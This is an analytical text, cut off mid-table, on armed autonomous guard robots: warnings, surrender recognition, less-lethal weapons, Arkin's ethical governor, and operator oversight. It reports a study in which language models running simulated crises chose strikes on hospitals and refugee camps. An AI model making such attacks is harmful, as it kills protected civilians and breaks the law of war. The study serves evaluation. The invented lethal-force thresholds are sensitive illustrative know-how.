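A robot that risks only itself can spend its time on steps short of killing. A guard robot's full escalation of force would be a spoken challenge, then a light or siren, a warning shot, a less-lethal weapon and finally lethal fire. The walker in the earlier example is 100 metres away and will bring a bomb within range of the post in about 47 seconds. The times in this table are invented.

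| Step | Time | What the response may reveal | An innocent reason for not stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken challenge in two languages | 15 seconds | Whether he hears, understands and is willing to obey | He is deaf, or speaks a third language |
| Searchlight and siren | 8 seconds | Whether he notices the post at all | He is blind, or the light dazzles him |
| Warning shot | 5 seconds | Whether he will go on at the risk of his life | He panics and runs the wrong way |
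| Less-lethal shot | 5 seconds | Whether he keeps coming even when hurt | He is stunned and stumbles forward |
| Lethal fire | None left to wait | Nothing that could still help him | – |

The steps before lethal fire take 33 seconds, which leaves 14 seconds to spare. If the same man runs, he arrives in only 12 seconds, before the robot has finished its spoken warning. The robot could save time by using the light and the loudspeaker together. It also needs a less-lethal weapon with enough range. A Taser reaches only about ten metres, so it can't stop a bomber before he comes within 30 metres, where his bomb can kill.

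A good sequence of warnings appeals to a different sense each time, because repeating a warning may reveal nothing new. In the earlier example, a flagged person who had ignored the loudspeaker was 36 percent likely to be an attacker. Suppose nine in ten attackers would ignore a second signal too. If the robot repeats its words, nine in ten of the harmless people may also keep walking, because whatever kept them from understanding the first time still does, and the estimate stays at 36 percent. If the robot switches on a searchlight instead, perhaps only two in ten of the harmless people keep walking. Most of them are then out of danger, and the estimate for anyone still approaching rises to about 72 percent.

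Warning shots are harder to interpret. A person who runs after hearing one may only be frightened, and a patrol that hears one may think it is under attack and fire back.

### People who cannot obey

*The risks of autonomous weapons* (2022), an article on disability rights, lists many people who would fail a robot's challenge for innocent reasons. Deaf people cannot hear an order, blind people cannot see a light, and colour-blind people may mistake a red signal for a green one. People with intellectual disabilities may not understand what the robot is ordering them to do, and people with psychosocial disabilities (those linked to mental health) may shout, move suddenly or not respond at all. Voice recognition may reject someone who speaks slowly or indistinctly, which matters for a robot like the SGR-A1 that listens for an access code. A wheelchair or crutches also change a person's height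 and speed, and software may mistake the equipment for a weapon.

These failures have already led to deaths. The article reports that soldiers in Cameroon shot dead a 43-year-old man with intellectual and hearing impairments because he did not answer their questions. In Jerusalem, Israeli police killed an autistic Palestinian man on his way to an educational institution, allegedly because he did not react as they expected. The article also cites an estimate, based on cases from 2013 to 2015, that 30 to 50 percent of the people killed by American police had disabilities.

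Children, people who do not speak the language of the warning and people in panic can also fail to obey it. A five-year-old may walk towards the voice because he is drawn to it. Someone fleeing gunfire may hear the order clearly but keep approaching because he is more afraid of the gunfire.

All the killers in these cases were human, so the cases show that challenges fail but not that robots would fail more often. The article responds that people can be held accountable for their prejudices, whereas machines would repeat those prejudices on a larger scale. Human Rights Watch adds that an operator who does not understand why the software picked someone out may be unable to correct it in time. A human sentry can also walk over and take a confused person by the arm, which a gun on a tower cannot do.

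Engineers could fix some of this. A robot can speak twenty languages and show a picture of a person stopping, which few sentries can do. More training data would help less, according to the article, because disabilities vary too much to fit the fixed categories that such software uses. Someone may also understand a warning but be unable to obey it, such as a man who is ordered to turn back when his wheelchair is stuck in mud. Murto (2026), in *Civilian protection has a dependency chain problem*, points out that for many people with disabilities, protective measures such as warnings depend on helpers, devices and accessible communication. Designers should therefore test whether people can do what the robot orders, as well as whether they can hear it.

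### Can a machine recognise surrender?

The defector in the night approach wants to surrender, and the law protects him once he clearly shows this. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, argues that machines will struggle to recognise surrender. He grants that robots may learn to tell soldiers from civilians in some settings, but to recognise surrender they must also see what a soldier is doing, for instance that he has dropped his weapon, left cover and raised his hands.

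The robot must then work out what the gesture means, and the signs of surrender vary between countries and kinds of unit. In Sparrow's analysis, someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting, to place himself under the enemy's control, and to signal this in a way that nobody could reasonably miss. A robot therefore has to infer intentions, which the airport officers did badly.

Some surrenders are also fake. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is perfidy, a war crime, and a robot that accepted every surrender as real would encourage it. Soldiers could put up their hands whenever a robot came near and pick up their rifles when it left. If the robot instead treated some surrenders as fake, it would sometimes shoot people who were really surrendering. Sparrow also notes that a robot probably cannot take prisoners, so someone who surrenders to one when no soldiers are near may be entitled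 to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. It would be disastrous if armies therefore came to regard every surrender to a machine as a trick.

Arkin would accept a robot that does as well as real soldiers, who sometimes shoot people who have their hands up. Sparrow thinks this standard may be too low, because soldiers are sometimes careless and their victims are owed better. He considers requiring the robot to match soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check, or to be nearly perfect, since a machine need not share human limits. He doesn't choose between these standards, but in 2015 he expected that even the lowest might be unachievable for some time.

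Part of his case has weakened since then. Software now routinely estimates the position of a person's limbs from video, and years ago the SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise a dropped weapon and raised hands, but interpreting the gesture is still difficult.

Sparrow also examines ways round the problem, and they look different at a guard post:

- A human could approve every attack. Sparrow objects that the weapon could then not work without communications, but a fixed gun with a cable loses less by this than a submarine does.
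- The robot could fire only at people who are already shooting. This would protect the defector but would not stop a man with a bomb.
- Soldiers could carry radio beacons that signal surrender. Sparrow doubts that militias would have them, and a defector might have left his behind.
- Armies could use such weapons only where surrender is rare or easy to recognise, as in air combat or attacks on submarines. That would rule out guard robots that fire on people.

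Sparrow is less concerned about a weapon on what he calls a tight leash, such as a torpedo fired at a ship that someone is watching. If the ship surrenders while the torpedo is in the water, its loss is a tragedy but not a crime. A weapon on a long leash may meet its target months after it was switched on, and no human has checked whether the target has surrendered. A guard robot left to fire by itself is on a long leash even though it never moves. Sparrow is undecided about such weapons. He thinks a commander might be entitled to accept responsibility for the risk of hitting someone who has surrendered if that risk is low enough, but he still feels that launching the weapon would be wrong.

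*Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) is more favourable to autonomous weapons. It accepts that they have real limits but regards their design as a step towards less brutal warfare.

A guard robot at a fixed post can tell people exactly how to surrender, by putting everything down, stepping back ten paces and lying flat. The robot then needs to recognise only where the person is and what he has left behind. If he is lying 60 metres away with empty hands, his sincerity matters much less, because he would have to get up and come closer before most kinds of bomb could hurt anyone at the post. The robot can keep watching him until a patrol arrives. People who cannot understand the instructions must still be able to surrender in the ordinary way.

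### Surrenders to machines in Ukraine

Soldiers in Ukraine have already surrendered to machines. In May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to live. Its operators dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to the Ukrainian lines. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. According to the brigade, one robot exploded at a dugout, and when another approached, the men inside held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, and a drone then led them to Ukrainian troops.

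In both cases, human operators watching the video decided to stop attacking. They understood a pleading gesture and a handwritten sign, neither of which is a standard signal. The cases are good evidence that people can surrender through a camera to the distant operator of a remote-controlled gun, but not that software can recognise a surrender. They are also a poor guide to how often such attempts succeed, because an army has more reason to publish its successes than a video of its drone killing a man with his hands up.

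### How dangerous less-lethal weapons are

No weapon reliably stops people without hurting them, though one that did would make most of these mistakes bearable. BMJ's *Rubber/plastic bullets used for crowd control can maim and kill* (2017) summarises a review of 26 medical articles covering 1,984 people injured by rubber bullets and similar projectiles. About 3 percent of them (53 people) died, and 15.5 percent of the survivors (300 people) were permanently disabled. Projectiles that penetrated the body caused 56 percent of the deaths. About half of those who died had been hit in the head or neck.

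The 3 percent figure probably overstates, by an unknown amount, the chance that a rubber bullet will kill the person it hits, because people who go home with a bruise never appear in medical articles. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA, 2022) cautions that the review's findings cannot show how common such injuries are. Later figures have the same gap. Physicians for Human Rights and the civil liberties network INCLO (2023) counted at least 2,190 people injured by such projectiles at protests since 2015. Most of the data came from people who went to an emergency room, so the lead author said it was impossible to estimate total deaths, according to NCJA's *Report counts injuries in thousands from crowd dispersing devices*.

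Eyes are especially vulnerable to rubber projectiles. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland* (Fierz, 2024) reports 36 known eye injuries from rubber pellets there since 1980. Regulators had approved such projectiles at energies they thought too low to pierce an eye, but a blow can destroy sight even if the eyeball stays intact.

A robot might fire less-lethal shots more safely than a frightened police officer because it can measure the distance and aim away from the head. Scattershot would lose that advantage because the robot can't aim each pellet. How serious an injury becomes also depends on how soon the victim gets medical care. A farmer hit in the stomach at an unstaffed post could wait an hour for help, so the army should treat a less-lethal shot as more dangerous there than at a staffed gate.

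Tear gas and pepper spray look safer. *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control*, a review of cases from 1990 to 2015, found two deaths and 58 permanent disabilities among 5,131 injured people. But the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare, while allowing it for law enforcement. A robot could therefore lawfully use it at a prison but not against enemy soldiers at a front line.

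The treaty also bans stronger chemicals that incapacitate people temporarily, such as sedatives, as weapons of war. In 2021 its members decided that police may not spray chemicals that act on the central nervous system either. These chemicals are dangerous because a dose that quickly knocks out a strong man can kill a child or someone who is ill. In 2002 Russia used an opioid gas to help end a siege in a Moscow theatre, and about 130 hostages died, most of them from the effects of the gas.

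### Must a guard capture when it can?

In law enforcement, killing is a last resort, so a guard must use lesser force when that would be enough. Lawyers disagree about whether this also applies in war. In 2009 the Red Cross published guidance saying that soldiers should not kill an enemy when there is manifestly no need to. The American law professor Ryan Goodman argued in 2013 that the law requires capture in some narrow circumstances. Schmitt replied that the law contains no such duty and that an enemy fighter remains a lawful target until he is hors de combat.

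The practical argument against a duty to capture is that soldiers would die trying to capture people. That argument is weaker for a robot, which can hold its fire at no risk to itself and keep its gun on someone while it calls for help. But soldiers still have to go out and search the person, who may be waiting to attack them with a grenade.

The philosopher Patrick Lin thinks better machines should change what the law requires. In Popular Science's *The Mathematics of Murder*, he argues that the laws of war authorise soldiers to make enemies unable to fight, not to kill them. On his view, a robot that killed almost everyone it shot at could break the rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The article describes a hypothetical robot accurate enough to shoot enemies in the leg. It also cites a Red Cross proposal to ban weapons that kill more than 25 percent of their victims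 in the field or 5 percent in hospital, which states never adopted. Lin's reading of the law is close to Goodman's, and Schmitt would reject it. Aiming at the legs is a poor substitute for a less-lethal weapon, because a leg wound can bleed fatally and leaves a bomber's hands free.

### The example with a less-lethal weapon

The earlier threshold compared killing with holding fire. Now suppose the guard also has a less-lethal weapon that stops 70 percent of attackers, and that hitting a harmless person with it counts as 0.05 of a death. This covers both the chance of killing him and the harm of an injury such as a lost eye. As before, an attacker would kill four people, and lethal fire always stops him. If p is the probability that the person is an attacker, the expected losses are:

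- holding fire: 4p
- less-lethal shot: 0.05 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × 4p
- lethal shot: 1 − p

The less-lethal shot is better than holding fire when p is above 0.05 / 2.85, or about 1.8 percent. Lethal fire is better than the less-lethal shot only when p is above 0.95 / 2.15, or about 44 percent.

| Probability of an attacker | Loss from holding fire | Loss from a less-lethal shot | Loss from a lethal shot |
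|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 8.7% (flagged) | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| 36% (also ignored the warning) | 1.44 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 2.40 | 0.74 | 0.40 |

The guard would no longer kill the person at 36 percent. For every 1,000 people who approach, it would fire rubber bullets at the 3 harmless people it would otherwise have killed, and most of them would live. However, about 0.5 attackers would also get through as a result and kill about 2 people at the post.

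Under the formula, the guard may also use force much earlier. A flagged person is 8.7 percent likely to be an attacker, well above the threshold of 1.8 percent. A guard that fired at every flagged person, perhaps because they were running and there was no time for a warning, would hit about 20 harmless people per 1,000 instead of 3. Fewer innocent people would die than under the lethal rule, but many more would be hurt. If the guard warns people first, those who stop are only about 1.1 percent likely to be attackers, which is below the threshold, so it should leave them alone.

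The thresholds depend heavily on how bad it is to harm an innocent person. If that harm counts ten times as much, they rise to about 15 and 89 percent. The guard would then hold fire on someone who had only been flagged, but would still use the less-lethal weapon on someone who had ignored the warning.

The upper threshold is also based on the assumption that the guard has time for only one shot. If it has time for another, it can use the less-lethal weapon first and check whether the person keeps approaching. Suppose one in ten harmless people keeps approaching after being hit by that weapon. Someone who does so is then about 63 percent likely to be an attacker, which is above the original 20 percent threshold for lethal fire but below the stricter 71 percent threshold. If the person falls and can no longer fight, he is hors de combat and the guard must stop firing.

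### How people judge robots that challenge them

Psychologists have tested what people think of a guard robot that uses force on someone who may just be confused. In *Trusting Robocop*, Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019) showed 200 people recruited online a two-minute video of a robot checking badges at a secure building. The robot let two men through and refused a third, who looked puzzled and came closer to scan his badge again. After a final warning, the robot drove him off with a strobe light. The researchers designed the scene to leave it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault.

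Viewers were fairly cautious about using such a robot. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their wish to see one 3.46 for a military site, 2.57 for a college campus and 2.00 for a home. Women trusted the robot somewhat more than men did. The researchers suggest this may be partly because the people in the video and the robot's voice were all male.

Trust also depends on what people are told about the robot's purpose. *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), a similar experiment with 320 people, found that the robot's reliability affected how much people trusted it, and its stated intentions affected how trustworthy they thought it was. In *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024) told 340 people that the robot was meant to protect either others or itself. People trusted it more when it was meant to protect others, and the results suggest that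 intent may matter most when the robot has discretion over how to act. This fits the argument that a machine has no life of its own to defend. But the researchers changed only the description, so an army could gain the same trust just by describing its robot this way.

*Politeness Counts* (2022) reports four experiments in which people saw pictures or animations of a human or robot guard controlling access. Polite guards made a much better impression, and it made no difference whether the guard was a robot. A courteous challenge adds just a few words, so it would be worth using even if it persuaded only a few more people to stop. However, the experiments measured impressions, not obedience, and no participant faced an armed robot.

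## Attempts to program restraint into the machine

A robot has no life of its own to protect, so it can warn an approaching person and wait, but it will do so only if its software makes it. The best-known attempt to write such software is Ronald Arkin's. MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* quotes the main recommendations of his 2007 report. The robot should suppress unethical actions before carrying them out, have ethical limits built into its ordinary behaviours from the start, and have "affective functions", the software counterparts of emotions. Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision", according to an extract in Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008).

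With funding from the US Army Research Office, Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built prototypes of an "ethical governor", which blocks unlawful shots, and an "ethical adaptor", which takes weapons away from a robot after it has made mistakes.

### The ethical governor

Arkin named the governor after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out, so every proposed use of lethal force has to pass through it. As Arkin and colleagues describe it, the governor considers a shot only if lethal force is authorised, there is a military need for it and someone has accepted responsibility. It then applies four tests:

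1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty?
2. Does any prohibition apply? The prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a single one is enough to block the shot.
3. Does any obligation apply? At least one rule of engagement must require the robot to fire.
4. Is there a proportionate way to fire? The governor searches through the available weapons, firing patterns and positions for a combination that is likely to stop the target with the least harm to bystanders. If it finds no acceptable one, the robot holds its fire.

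Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, require each rule to include a logical formula. One prohibition, for example, applies when the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. When the governor blocks a shot, it shows the operator which rule the shot would have broken, and the planning software can look for another course of action. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor sends friendly forces a request to take him prisoner.

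The third test is stricter than the law, which lets a soldier shoot an enemy fighter even when no order requires it. The test would have protected the girl who reported the position of Paul Scharre's team, unless the robot's orders had required it to shoot scouts. But if a commander orders the robot to engage anyone inside the wire, the obligation to fire also covers farmers who cross it.

Arkin and colleagues had no software equivalent of compassion. They argue that a robot that strictly obeys the law and its orders is compassionate in effect, because the law already protects civilians and the wounded. But the soldiers who spared the girl did more than the law required.

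### The governor and the night approach

Suppose a robot with this governor proposes to shoot the silent figure when he is 36 percent likely to be an attacker. Its commander has set the required certainty at 71 percent, the stricter threshold from the earlier example. The proposal fails the first test because 36 percent is too low, so the robot holds its fire and looks for more evidence. It switches on a searchlight, the man keeps walking, and the estimate rises to about 72 percent.

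The man now counts as identified, and the sensor software passes to the rules the facts that he is inside the permitted zone, is armed, and has ignored two signals. No prohibition applies, because there is no hospital or shrine nearby and he has not raised his hands. An obligation applies, because the robot's orders require it to stop armed people who ignore two signals. There are houses behind him, so the governor selects a single rifle shot instead of a grenade, and the robot fires.

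Once the approaching figure passes the first test, the 28 percent chance that he is harmless no longer affects the decision. The governor's estimate of collateral harm covers bystanders and property but not the target, so if he is alone in a field, the expected number of civilian casualties is zero, even though he may be a farmer. The risk of killing him by mistake affects the decision only through the certainty threshold, so whoever sets that threshold still makes the moral choice that the threshold formula was meant to expose.

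A defector might hold his rifle above his head with both hands to show that he is surrendering. If the software classifies him only as an armed man, it will not apply the rule against shooting someone who is surrendering.

### What the simulations demonstrated

Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in MissionLab, a robot simulator. In one test, a simulated drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a zone where it was permitted to attack. Its control software proposed an attack, as it did for every identified enemy. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, and the system informed the commander.

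The test showed that the governor could apply a rule to facts it already had. In the simulation, the soldiers were enemies and the software had data identifying the place as a cemetery. A real drone would have to identify both from its cameras, and the test did not measure how often it would get them wrong.

The ethical adaptor deals with mistakes after a shot. It compares the harm the robot predicted with the harm it later detects or is told about, and adds points to a variable called guilt, though Arkin and colleagues make clear that the robot feels nothing. As the points accumulate, the adaptor disables the most destructive weapons first. At the maximum, 100 points in their example, it disables all weapons until a human overrides the adaptor or reviews what happened, but the robot can still keep watch.

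In the example, a simulated helicopter bombs an enemy unit and expects no civilian harm, but the bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The adaptor multiplies the points by 0.75 because the mission is of medium importance:

| Cause | Weight | Amount | Points after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties on the robot's own side | Infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
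| Civilian casualties beyond what the target justified | 50 | 1 | 37.5 |
| Building damage beyond what the target justified | 25 | 1 | 18.75 |
| Total | | | 57.75 |

The helicopter loses its bombs. It attacks another target with missiles, causes more unexpected civilian casualties, and loses the rest of its weapons.

Arkin and colleagues stress that the weights are arbitrary placeholders, but the scoring structure matters too. Most of the points come from harm beyond what the target justified. If the target had been important enough to justify the two deaths, they would have added only 1.5 points. The multiplier also falls to 0.5 for an important mission and rises to 1 for an unimportant one, so the robot is slowest to disarm itself when its commander most wants it to fight.

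Under the same weights, a guard robot would get 51 points, before scaling, for each farmer it killed. Its gun would lock after it killed two farmers on an unimportant mission, three on one of medium importance or four on an important one. It would also lock after the robot killed one soldier from its own side. The adaptor can count these deaths only if someone goes out, identifies the body and reports it. It also counts each robot's mistakes separately, so a hundred robots with the same fault could kill two or three hundred farmers before all their guns locked. An army would do better to disable every robot with the same software after the first unexplained death.

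Still, a gun that stops after a few mistakes is safer than one that never stops. Nothing in this design can make a robot use more force because of earlier events, whereas a human sentry may well do so after losing a friend.

### The objection that the hard part comes first

Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, gives the main objection to the governor. The robot has to classify the person in front of it before it can apply any coded rule, and classification depends heavily on context. A rule against shooting civilians doesn't protect a farmer if the robot mistakes him for a fighter. Classification is hardest in wars where fighters wear no uniform, and people find it difficult too.

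Arkin and colleagues openly assume that robots will be able to identify targets accurately and measure their own uncertainty. They expect machines to eventually outdo humans at this because machines have more kinds of sensor, process data faster and can combine views from many places. They say a robot should hold fire and gather more evidence until its uncertainty is low enough.

That works when the robot's confidence is low and it has time to look again, but not when it assigns high confidence to a wrong identification, as the school gun detector reportedly did when it gave a bag of crisps a 90 percent rating. Such a mistake would pass the first test, and the later tests would then be based on it.

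A governor is well suited to cases where the robot perceives the situation correctly but proposes something unlawful, such as firing at a man with his hands up. In most of the checkpoint shootings in Iraq and Afghanistan, however, soldiers wrongly believed that a driver was attacking. A governor could have prevented many of those deaths too, but only if its commander had set a high certainty threshold, since the coded law would have added little protection.

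Spiegel allows that robots may one day classify people better than soldiers do, since software already outperforms most experts in some parts of medicine, such as radiology. But radiology software can learn from past cases because radiologists often find out later whether a patient had cancer, whereas people seldom find out whether a guard robot classified someone correctly.

### A list of duties

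Another way to program ethics is to list the duties that each action would break. In *Cake, death, and trolleys*, Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018) propose a simple format for this, based on the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory that people have several basic duties that can conflict. They wanted a public collection of dilemmas for testing machines, including ones that are trivial for people, such as whether to bake someone a cake or kill them.

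Each action becomes a row of eight numbers, with 1 for a duty it breaks and 0 for one it does not. In order, the numbers record whether the action:

- harms the machine's owner or user
- harms another person
- harms an animal
- damages property
- allows something else to cause harm
- overrides the user's choice
- deceives someone or breaks faith
- violates privacy

The example is a self-driving car that must either hit a child or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. Hitting the child is represented as (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and swerving as (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0). Both lists have a 1 in sixth place because the car takes the decision away from its passenger.

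The same format can describe a guard robot that decides without its operator. Leaving aside the privacy of the person on camera, the rows are:

| Action | If he is a farmer | If he is a bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Stop him with a rubber bullet | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Kill him | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |

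The format leaves out nearly everything the guard needs to consider. It puts killing a farmer in the same row as killing a bomber or bruising either of them with a rubber bullet. The columns differ only in the row for holding fire, and the guard can't use that row unless it already knows which column applies. The format also has no place to record that the approaching person is 36 percent likely to be a bomber.

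A developer could add a column for harm to innocent people and replace the 1s with expected losses. With four people at risk, holding fire would then score 1.44 for allowing harm, and killing the approaching person would score 0.64 for harming an innocent person. But the guard still couldn't choose until someone decided how to weigh one kind of harm against the other, which is the decision on which the force threshold is based.

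Bjørgen and colleagues designed their format for comparing known outcomes and do not claim that it is the best one, so this is not a serious criticism of them. A list of duties could still be a useful basic test, since a robot that rates calling out to a farmer and shooting him as morally equal should not be armed.

### Is there a logical limit?

Englert and colleagues used trolley cases to show how missing information can make a good moral code fail. They also argue that some moral decisions are impossible for any computer, even with all the information. In their last case, the villainess claims to have reformed and delivers new software to control the railway switch. A robot that can read all of the code must keep her in custody if the software could ever send a train towards the workmen, and otherwise release her.

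The proof starts from the undecidability of the halting problem, a result in computer science that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a second program that takes any program's code and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code as input. If the checker predicts that it would stop, the second program runs for ever, and if the checker predicts that it would run for ever, the second program stops. When the second program is given its own code, the checker's prediction is always wrong, so the checker cannot exist.

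Englert and colleagues show that no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever reach a particular instruction, such as the one that misdirects the train. This holds even for programs that are certain to finish quickly. The robot must therefore sometimes release a guilty programmer, imprison an innocent one, or never reach a decision.

They describe a military version in which drones inspect the software of self-driving vehicles and destroy those with malicious code. They concede that such cases may be rare and artificial. The proof also has little bearing on the night approach, where the robot has to judge a man's intentions rather than a computer program. The robot can always reach some decision before he arrives, but it is hard to reach the right one.

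No general method can let inspectors determine, for every possible program, whether it could ever order the gun to fire when it should not. But a manufacturer can write a particular program so that its behaviour can be proved. Englert and colleagues recommend requiring manufacturers to provide such a proof in a form that a computer can check. This would be practical for a small governor with a few dozen rules. An inspector could then be certain that the gun will not fire once the software has recorded a surrender, but would still have to test how often the software recognises one.

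Even a proven governor protects people only as long as its owner does not alter it. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) found that a small change can make an ethical control layer harmful, because a robot that can predict what will hurt people can use those predictions to hurt them.

### Software that can only hold fire

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have proposed software that is less ambitious than Arkin's governor. Its only function would be to stop an attack when it recognised a protected symbol, such as a red cross, or a person surrendering. It would not have to decide that anyone was a lawful target.

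Software that can only hold fire is easier to defend than Arkin's governor because its job is simpler and its mistakes are less dangerous. It can look for the red cross emblem, which was designed to be easy to recognise, but no such sign identifies a person who intends to attack. If Arkin's governor wrongly classifies a farmer as a fighter, it may permit a shot that kills him. If software that can only hold fire fails to notice a defector's raised hands, he is in the same danger as he would have been without it. An army could also add this software to a gun that a human fires, so people could accept it without accepting autonomous weapons.

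Suppose an operator, like the guard in the earlier example, would shoot 3 harmless people and 1.7 attackers for every 1,000 people who approach. One of the harmless people is a defector with his hands up. If the software recognises 80 percent of surrenders, it saves 0.8 lives on average. If it also mistakes 2 percent of attackers for people surrendering, it lets through 0.034 attackers, who kill about 0.14 people. On these invented figures the software is worth having, but it does not protect the other two harmless people, a farmer and a deaf man, because they make no sign it could recognise.

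The software can still cause harm. Attackers may fake a surrender or misuse the emblem, which is also a problem for human guards. The operator may also check less carefully because he expects the software to catch his mistakes. If that led him to shoot one more harmless person per 1,000, the software would cause more deaths than it prevented.

### Language models and the law of war

With large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, engineers would not have to turn each rule into a formula, because the models have already learned a great deal of law from text. Armed forces are exploring them mainly for planning and advice. Researchers have begun to test how accurately the models describe the rules and whether they follow them.

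In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models on their knowledge of the rules. They used language models to write questions from American military documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics, then checked the questions by hand. The final test had 519 multiple-choice questions, each with three possible answers. The average scores they list range from 81.1 percent for the small model Mistral 7B to 95.4 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. No model refused more than 1.7 percent of the questions.

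The models were better at identifying facts in a scenario than at weighing competing values or applying proportionality under uncertainty. Some questions are also easier than a real decision. One asks about an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians, and a wrong answer is that the law never protects civilians killed incidentally. Another is about paperwork for generals' financial disclosures. Johns and colleagues warn that high scores do not make a model ready for autonomous use.

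In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) used simulated international crises to study whether models follow the rules. In each simulation, a single model ran six imaginary countries, which interacted for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to military strikes. Five of the listed actions were strikes on purely civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, divided equally among crises in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

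| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

Every model chose some civilian targets. The six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, and even Llama 3.1 attacked civilians in only a little over 1 percent of them, but a single attack on a hospital is grave. Expected civilian casualties per strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a power station, also rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

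Drinkall acknowledges that the set-up may have encouraged violence, since half the available actions were strikes. The study also didn't compare the models with human players, so it can't show whether officers would have done better. Newer models may behave differently.

GPT-4o, which was in both studies, shared the top score on the questions about military rules but attacked civilian targets in about a third of its simulations. The tests differed in many ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a model can answer questions about a rule correctly and still break it when the rule is one consideration among many in a long crisis. Anyone who wants to put a language model in a guard robot should therefore test its behavior as well as its answers about the rules.

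Both studies described the situation to the model in words, so neither tested its judgement of a person in view. In Drinkall's simulations, the list of actions identified a target as a hospital or a refugee camp, which tested whether the model would attack a target already labelled as civilian. The ARMOR questions supplied the relevant facts, sometimes including that an opposing force had shown hostile intent. A guard robot has to judge intent itself, from evidence such as a heat camera image and a person's failure to answer.

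DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a programme called ASIMOV to develop measures of how ethically difficult a situation is for an autonomous system and how ready the system is to handle it. For a guard robot, these measures should cover false alarms, misses and how often the robot requests help when it should.

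## Whether a human who approves each shot improves the decision

Testing a guard robot's software can reveal its mistakes but will not remove them all, so many people who accept such machines want a human to approve each shot. The operator can prevent a mistaken shooting only if he has time to look, can see what the software has misread, and is willing to overrule it.

### How many seconds are left

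A person 100 metres away reaches the post in about 71 seconds at a walk (1.4 metres a second) or 20 seconds at a run (5 metres a second). If they carry the bomb from the earlier example, which kills from 30 metres, they come within its range in 50 or 14 seconds. Other steps use up much of that time. The durations of those steps in this table are invented.

| | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the bomb is in range | 50 seconds | 14 seconds |
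| Software detects and tracks him | 4 | 4 |
| Operator notices the alert and finds the picture | 5 | 5 |
| Spoken challenge, with time to respond | 15 | 15 |
| Gun aims and fires | 1 | 1 |
| Left for the decision | 25 seconds | None (11 too few) |

The operator can study the picture while the loudspeaker plays the challenge, but he would have only about four seconds to watch the runner and would have to decide before the challenge finished. Detecting people earlier helps far more than hurrying the operator. If the robot detected the runner at 300 metres, the operator would have another 40 seconds. Speed is therefore a weaker argument for automatic fire on open ground, where cameras have a long range, than at a gate on a city street.

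An army that wants to use fewer soldiers will give each operator several guns. On South Korea's old border fence, each post had an alarm every four and a half minutes on average. Suppose alarms come at random and an operator needs 20 seconds to check each one. If he covers five posts, an alarm waits about 6 seconds on average before he starts checking it. If he covers ten, it waits about 29 seconds, by which time a person carrying a bomb may be close enough to use it. If he covers fourteen, alarms arrive faster than he can check them.

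The operator could keep up with ten posts by spending 10 seconds on each alarm instead of 20, but he would then have less time to judge each person. Better software would send him fewer false alarms, but it would not help much if attackers approached several posts at once.

### Advice from a robot that was guessing

Extra time does little to help an operator who accepts whatever the machine recommends. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people give up their own judgement when a robot disagrees.

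Each participant sent a simulated armed drone to 12 places. At each place, the participant saw eight grey aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer. The participant answered again, then either fired a missile or withdrew.

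The researchers had shown participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and had told them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths. The robot warned that it could make mistakes. Participants did not know that its advice was random and would disagree with them half the time, whether they were right or wrong.

| | Students in a laboratory | Americans online |
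|---|---|---|
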